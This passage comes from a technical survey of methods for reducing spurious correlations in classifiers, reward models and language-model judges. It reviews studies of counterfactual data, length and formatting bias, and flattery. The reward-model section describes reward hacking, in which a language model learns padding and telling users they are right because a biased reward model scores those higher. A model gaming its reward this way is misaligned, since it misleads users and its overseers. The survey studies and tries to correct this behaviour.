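Suppose clothing accounts for 70% of complaints on the old site and 30% on the new one, and half the reviews on each site are complaints. "Bad, it broke" is clearly a complaint but doesn't identify the product, so the classifier gives "Clothing" a probability of 70%. Reweighting multiplies this by 0.15/0.35 and the 30% for other products by 0.35/0.15, which lowers "Clothing" to 30%. If a complaint mentions sleeves and the classifier gives "Clothing" 99%, reweighting lowers that only to 95%. An invariant model would have to guess on "Bad, it broke", while the adapted model would classify about 70% of such reviews correctly.

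Results on images matched this reasoning. Sun and colleagues trained models to sort coloured digits, and to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays with the patient's sex as Z. As the association between Y and Z moved away from its training value, ordinary models got steadily worse, while the performance of invariant models stayed level. Adapted models matched the invariant ones where Y and Z were unrelated and did better elsewhere.

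The method did not help on text. Average accuracy on MNLI was 82.6% with adaptation and 82.7% with ordinary training, because the test data had nearly the same mix as the training data. On the online comments in CivilComments, where Z was whether a comment concerned a minority group, adaptation lowered average accuracy from 88.0% to 85.0%. Accuracy on the worst group shows a further cost:

| Training method | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
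|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Training adjusted to balance the groups, no adaptation | 76.3% | 79.3% |
| The same, with adaptation | 63.8% | 74.9% |

Adapting to a test set where negation still predicts contradiction restores the shortcut, at the expense of the rare sentences that break the pattern.

The method also needs a value of Z for each training text. Sun and colleagues filled in missing values with predictions and report that accuracy barely dropped. But on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.3% to 66.6% when about 94% of the values were missing. Because the method assumes anti-causal data, it suits the clothing tag better than helpfulness votes.

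An adapted model is designed to use sentiment whenever it is informative, so it fails a sentiment stress test. That failure is acceptable if the only objection to using sentiment is that its association with the label might change, but not if a site wants warnings to rank as high as praise regardless of how its readers vote. Sun and colleagues likewise acknowledge that in some uses a model must not rely on a sensitive attribute, however much doing so improves accuracy.

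### Training on edited pairs

A developer can add good pairs, if they are available, to the training data. A review with its sentiment flipped would keep its helpfulness label, but most research has used pairs in which an editor changes only the part of the text that determines the label, so that the label changes too. If someone reverses the verdict in a review of a zombie film, the word "zombies" appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

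Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced this approach in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked crowdworkers to make minimal edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs from SNLI, an older inference dataset based on image captions. The edits reduced a known flaw in SNLI that lets a model guess many labels from the second sentence alone.

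*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives figures for both tasks. It compares human edits with edits that the open model OLMo2-7B made using six versions of the paper's repeated-attempts method. People wrote all the edited test texts.

| Training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
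| With human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| With OLMo2-7B edits | 87.9–93.1% | 71.1–90.9% | 37.5–44.1% | 33.8–36.9% |

The SNLI columns are for edits to the second sentence. On film reviews, the model trained without edits did no better than guessing on the edited texts, and the best automatic edits nearly matched the human ones. On SNLI, where guessing scores about 33%, automatic edits barely helped. Adding edits also doubled the training data, which may explain part of the gain on original reviews. In the UNMASK study, BERT did about as well on film reviews without any edits.

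*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares two training sets of 8,300 examples each. One came from Kaushik's SNLI collection and contained 1,700 originals, with the rest edits. The other contained ordinary SNLI examples. RoBERTa models trained on the two sets had similar accuracy on MNLI, which has more varied sources. The edited set contained only 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edit repeats most of its original. On a stress test that added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, the model trained with edits did worse than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

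Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on edits can do harm. Suppose the second sentence of a pair is "The two children near the lady are eating something", and an editor turns it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, so a model learns to ignore it as it would a spurious word, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have made a contradiction. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that if edits cover too little of the useful information, training on them gives worse results on new data than training without edits.

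Their experiments with RoBERTa showed the same problem. Compared with ordinary training, training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced single words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits involving negation. More varied edits improved accuracy on MNLI even with the same number of examples. The crowdworkers had also often used negation to create contradictions, which strengthened the association between the two that the edits were supposed to weaken.

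A similar problem arises when an editor flips the sentiment of reviews for a helpfulness model by swapping only adjectives. The model learns that "great" and "awful" don't affect helpfulness, but complaints about a shoe's sole still appear mainly in negative reviews, so it can keep using them as a sign of sentiment.

### Newer ways of making the edits

One response, in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), was to drop the requirement that edits be minimal. Its automatically generated reviews led to better sentiment classification than Kaushik's human edits on most tests with new kinds of data, but the human edits worked better when the test texts were also human edits. *CoBA* (2025) targets several biases at once, including gender bias, and reports gains on both familiar and new data. *COFFEQA* (2026) applies edited examples to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one.

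Language models make it easy to edit examples, but the edited examples can end up with wrong labels. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models edit texts in six languages and added the results to the training data of a multilingual BERT. On sentence pairs, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points in English but fell by 1.3 to 3.8 in Swahili. On topic classification, the Swahili losses reached 8.1 points. Many of the edits to the topic data changed a classifier's prediction without changing the true topic, so the new training labels were wrong. Removing copied texts and texts in the wrong language improved the overall results.

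*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) aimed the edits at known shortcuts. The method first searches SNLI for two-word phrases that strongly predict a label. "Nobody is", for example, appears 1,784 times in second sentences, always with "contradiction". GPT-5-mini then edits the first sentence to change the label but keeps the second sentence the same, so the phrase appears with two conflicting labels. The method keeps an edit only if two language models both accept it.

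Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on 14,631 such pairs. This raised the share of test pairs in which it classified both members correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%. Training on the pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled for each pass through the data, kept that accuracy at 88.4% with the same gain on pairs.

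The mixing is a useful remedy for the loss on familiar data, but the experiment doesn't show how the model would do on new data. The same phrase search, editor and checkers produced both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the model may have learned patterns in GPT-5-mini's output along with better reasoning. Testing the model on MNLI, as Huang and colleagues did with the human edits, would help separate these effects.

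## Use on reward models and current language models

A helpfulness model that marks down complaints ranks some reviews too low. The same fault in a reward model affects more than rankings, because developers use the reward model's scores to train a language model. The language model learns to write long answers if they score higher whatever they contain, or to tell users that they are right if agreement scores higher, which researchers call reward hacking.

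A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b))

Here R(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, and σ converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change these probabilities. A tester can therefore compare the scores of a long and a short answer to the same prompt, but scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale.

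The parts of the stress test carry over as follows:

| Part | Review model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Text (X) | The review | The prompt and the answer |
| Label (Y) | Helpfulness votes | Which answer a person preferred |
| Prediction | Probability of "helpful" | The score |
| Nuisance variable (Z) | Sentiment | Length, flattery or formatting |

### From the reward model to the language model

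*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* traces how dependence on the nuisance variable Z passes from a reward model to a language model. The researchers wrote about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and marked whether the difference should affect the answer. They started with a 4-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. This model treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful.

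They then had Skywork, an open reward model, score identical answers under both versions of each prompt. Skywork gave higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person, and the gap was larger for answers that the language model had originally written for such prompts. A fixed bonus for one group would do no harm in training, because the training method compares only answers to the same prompt. But a reward model that scores a warm tone higher for one group and a plain list higher for another will train the language model to answer the two groups differently.

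After 1,000 training steps, the reward model gave the language model's answers higher scores, but language models acting as judges rated them lower on all four measures of equal treatment, which included whether the advice and the tone stayed the same. The most successful of four remedies swapped the words for race or gender, scored the answers for both groups under one prompt, and penalised a difference in their average scores. All four remedies slowed the growth of the bias, but none prevented it.

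### Penalising a named attribute

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (January 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' definition to reward models. Turning an answer of length 100 into a counterfactual of length 50 is hard, so the method applies the 2021 penalty to ordinary answers instead. It groups them by length and penalises differences between the groups' score distributions. One version compares all answers, and a conditional version makes the comparison separately among preferred answers and among rejected answers.

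The paper's causal graph supports the version that compares all answers, but the graph omits the prompt's effect on length. Requests for proofs get longer answers than requests for dates, so long and short answers could have different score distributions even if the reward model is invariant to length.

To test for flattery, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then used each reward model to train a language model based on Llama-3 8B, and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of prompts had the phrase in all 50 answers. The penalty on all answers reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%.

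The theory of independence signatures can explain why the conditional penalty did better. The researchers added the phrase according to the label, so it was independent of the rest of the answer only among answers with the same label. The figures may exaggerate the improvement, because a model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would count as a success. The suggested answer was always correct, so the experiment measured a verbal habit rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

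Another experiment used shoe reviews, with sentiment as the label and mentions of colour, size or style as nuisance variables. The researchers selected the data so that positive reviews were associated with one of these topics. For colour, the conditional penalty cut the measured bias from 15.48 to 2.45 (zero means no bias) and raised accuracy on reviews that didn't mention colour from 63.9% to 84.6%. On film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy on reviews without the chosen topic fell from 74.4% to 60.6%. The other version of the penalty raised that accuracy to 87.9% but removed less of the bias. A developer would have to test both versions to see which suits the data.

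The evidence on length is weaker. When the researchers ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a stronger penalty moved shorter answers towards the top. The answers differed in more than length, so the reward model may have either stopped rewarding length or begun to reward brevity.

### Training on rewritten answers

A penalty works only on attributes that someone has named and recorded. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from the qualities that should matter. Their method, Crome, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify qualities such as factual accuracy and relevance, then to rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The reward model learns to score an improved version above the original and the original above a degraded version. The researchers consider ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treat the rewrites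 as approximations.

These pairs teach a reward model what to respond to. To teach it what to ignore, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, a long and a short answer about waterproofing boots are equally useless to someone who asked about train times. With Δ as the difference between their scores, the training loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

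which is lowest when Δ is zero. No one has to name length as a nuisance variable or rewrite anything to change it. However, a reward model could satisfy these ties by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, and still favour length among relevant ones.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. On Chat-Hard, the benchmark's set of difficult conversations, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons.

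reWordBench is closer to a stress test, because it makes changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so Crome already had much of its lead on the unaltered answers.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that vary style, made by having a language model rewrite the worse of two answers to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. Training on these ties gave the best results on reWordBench, while training on the ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Imperfect style rewrites may be the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to pass a stress test.

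The theory behind Crome assumes that changing a quality such as completeness leaves nuisance attributes unchanged. In practice, a more complete answer is usually longer, and the researchers acknowledge that such links exist. The degraded and improved versions can therefore teach the reward model to favour length along with completeness, which the ties are meant to counteract.

### Separating features inside the model

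Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without both named attributes and rewrites. Their reward model, CausalRM, first converts a prompt and answer into an embedding, as an ordinary reward model does. It then splits the embedding into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Four pressures shape the split during training:

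- The score depends only on the causal part, which has to predict people's preferences.
- A penalty limits how much information each part can carry.
- A second predictor tries to guess the preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make it fail.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original embedding from both parts, so that neither can become empty.

None of these pressures identifies what causes a preference. If people in the training data tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices. The first pressure then pushes length toward the causal part, and the third pushes it away from the other part. Yang and colleagues prove that the right split can be recovered under certain conditions, but they describe recovering causes from preference data alone as an open problem.

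The measured results are better than this objection suggests. On mathematical problems, the researchers grouped the preferred answers by length and averaged the scores in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 with the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, and 0.12 with ODIN, a method designed to remove length bias. Without the second predictor, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

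Each group contains answers to different problems, though, so this is not a paired test, and opposite effects of length could cancel in the averages, as with the boots and sandals. The ordinary reward models in this experiment gave long answers lower scores, whereas people usually worry that reward models favor them.

To test for flattery, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training. At test time, they added it to answers of both kinds with a probability of 30%. Compared with training and testing on unaltered data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7. The phrase is a good planted marker, but it doesn't express agreement with the user, so the result is little evidence about flattery.

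Yang and colleagues also tested whether CausalRM responds to changes that should affect its scores. Changing the final answer to a mathematical problem shifted its scores more than those of the other reward models. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems like those in training, while those trained with the ordinary reward model solved 67.8%.

Most of the evidence for all three methods comes from small models released in 2024:

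| Method | What the developer must supply | Main models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Reward Hacking* | A named attribute, recorded for each answer | Llama-3 8B |
| Crome | A language model to choose qualities and rewrite answers | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| CausalRM | Only preference data | Qwen2.5 7B, in general and mathematical versions |

Yang and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter version, but that experiment measured accuracy and training time. None of the three papers tests a reward model behind a leading 2026 system. We can't tell from these experiments whether larger models represent quality and style more separately or learn subtler shortcuts.

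### When a longer answer is better

All three papers treat length as a nuisance, but a longer answer can be better because it says more. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests language models that act as judges, reading two answers and choosing the better one. Two of its sets of answer pairs separate the cases where extra length is a nuisance from those where it adds content.

Soumik tested judge models on 50 pairs of answers, each made up of an original and a version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding facts. The measure was the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these judges favored padding. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12.

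In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer was more complete, and the judges chose it in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that ignored everything that length affects would wrongly call these pairs ties.

Padding, meaning extra length with the content held fixed, is a better nuisance variable for these tests. Someone still has to decide whether an added example or explanation counts as content, and a sentiment flip that must keep every reported fact has the same difficulty. The kind of padding also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content but marked answers down for obvious filler, so it was responding to the appearance of substance rather than to word count.

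Formatting is easier to change without altering the content. Soumik compared answers in Markdown, which adds headings and lists, with the same content in plain prose. The five model judges' preferences for Markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that most of these judges overvalue formatting.

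### Paired tests on current judges

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran paired tests on five models from 2026 acting as judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The judges compared two answers to a mathematics or science question. Both answers were meant to be correct, but one was clearer and more coherent.

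For emotional tone, the researchers used 150 such pairs and rewrote one answer at a time to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, giving 1,193 altered prompts. For padding, they lengthened the better answer in 500 pairs and the worse answer in 500. They also sent every original prompt twice, since a judge can change its mind without any edit. Their measure of bias is

E = CR − RR

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated and RR is the share that stay the same after the edit. If 99% of verdicts survive repetition and 85% survive the edit, E is 14 points.

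Padding the better answer biased all five judges. The researchers counted a judge as biased if the 95% confidence interval for E lay entirely above 5 points. The five judges penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model in the same study, rewarded it. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed the newer judges' bias, because penalizing the worse answer leaves the verdict correct.

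Emotional tone also changed the verdicts, and it affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the 2024 ones. Averaged over the tone and padding tests, the 2026 judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% before the edits to 77–84% after, a drop of 12 to 17 percentage points for each judge.

The effect was larger in typed decision models, which resemble reward models in design and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. An emotional rewrite of the better answer lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Across several tests, including tone, the typical model's probability also changed by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. These shifts would matter if a developer used the probability as a reward.

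Other 2026 studies found smaller effects of length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a standard set of conversations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that edits meant to raise an answer's score, such as added length or appeals to authority, barely moved GPT-4.1's scores, while edits meant to lower the score reduced it by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations. The studies used different texts and measures, so they don't give a single figure for how strongly current judges react to length.

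Some of the reaction to tone may be justified. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, and Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check them again. The better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, so an angry rewrite that made it harder to follow could change which answer was better. Repeating a prompt doesn't correct for this or for the effects of rewording that Yang and colleagues measured with paraphrases in *Compared to What?*.

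The pattern of changed verdicts fits this concern. Some emotional rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation. The affected questions may be hard for any model to judge, or their rewrites may have changed more than tone. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only human judgements of the same pairs could tell these explanations apart.
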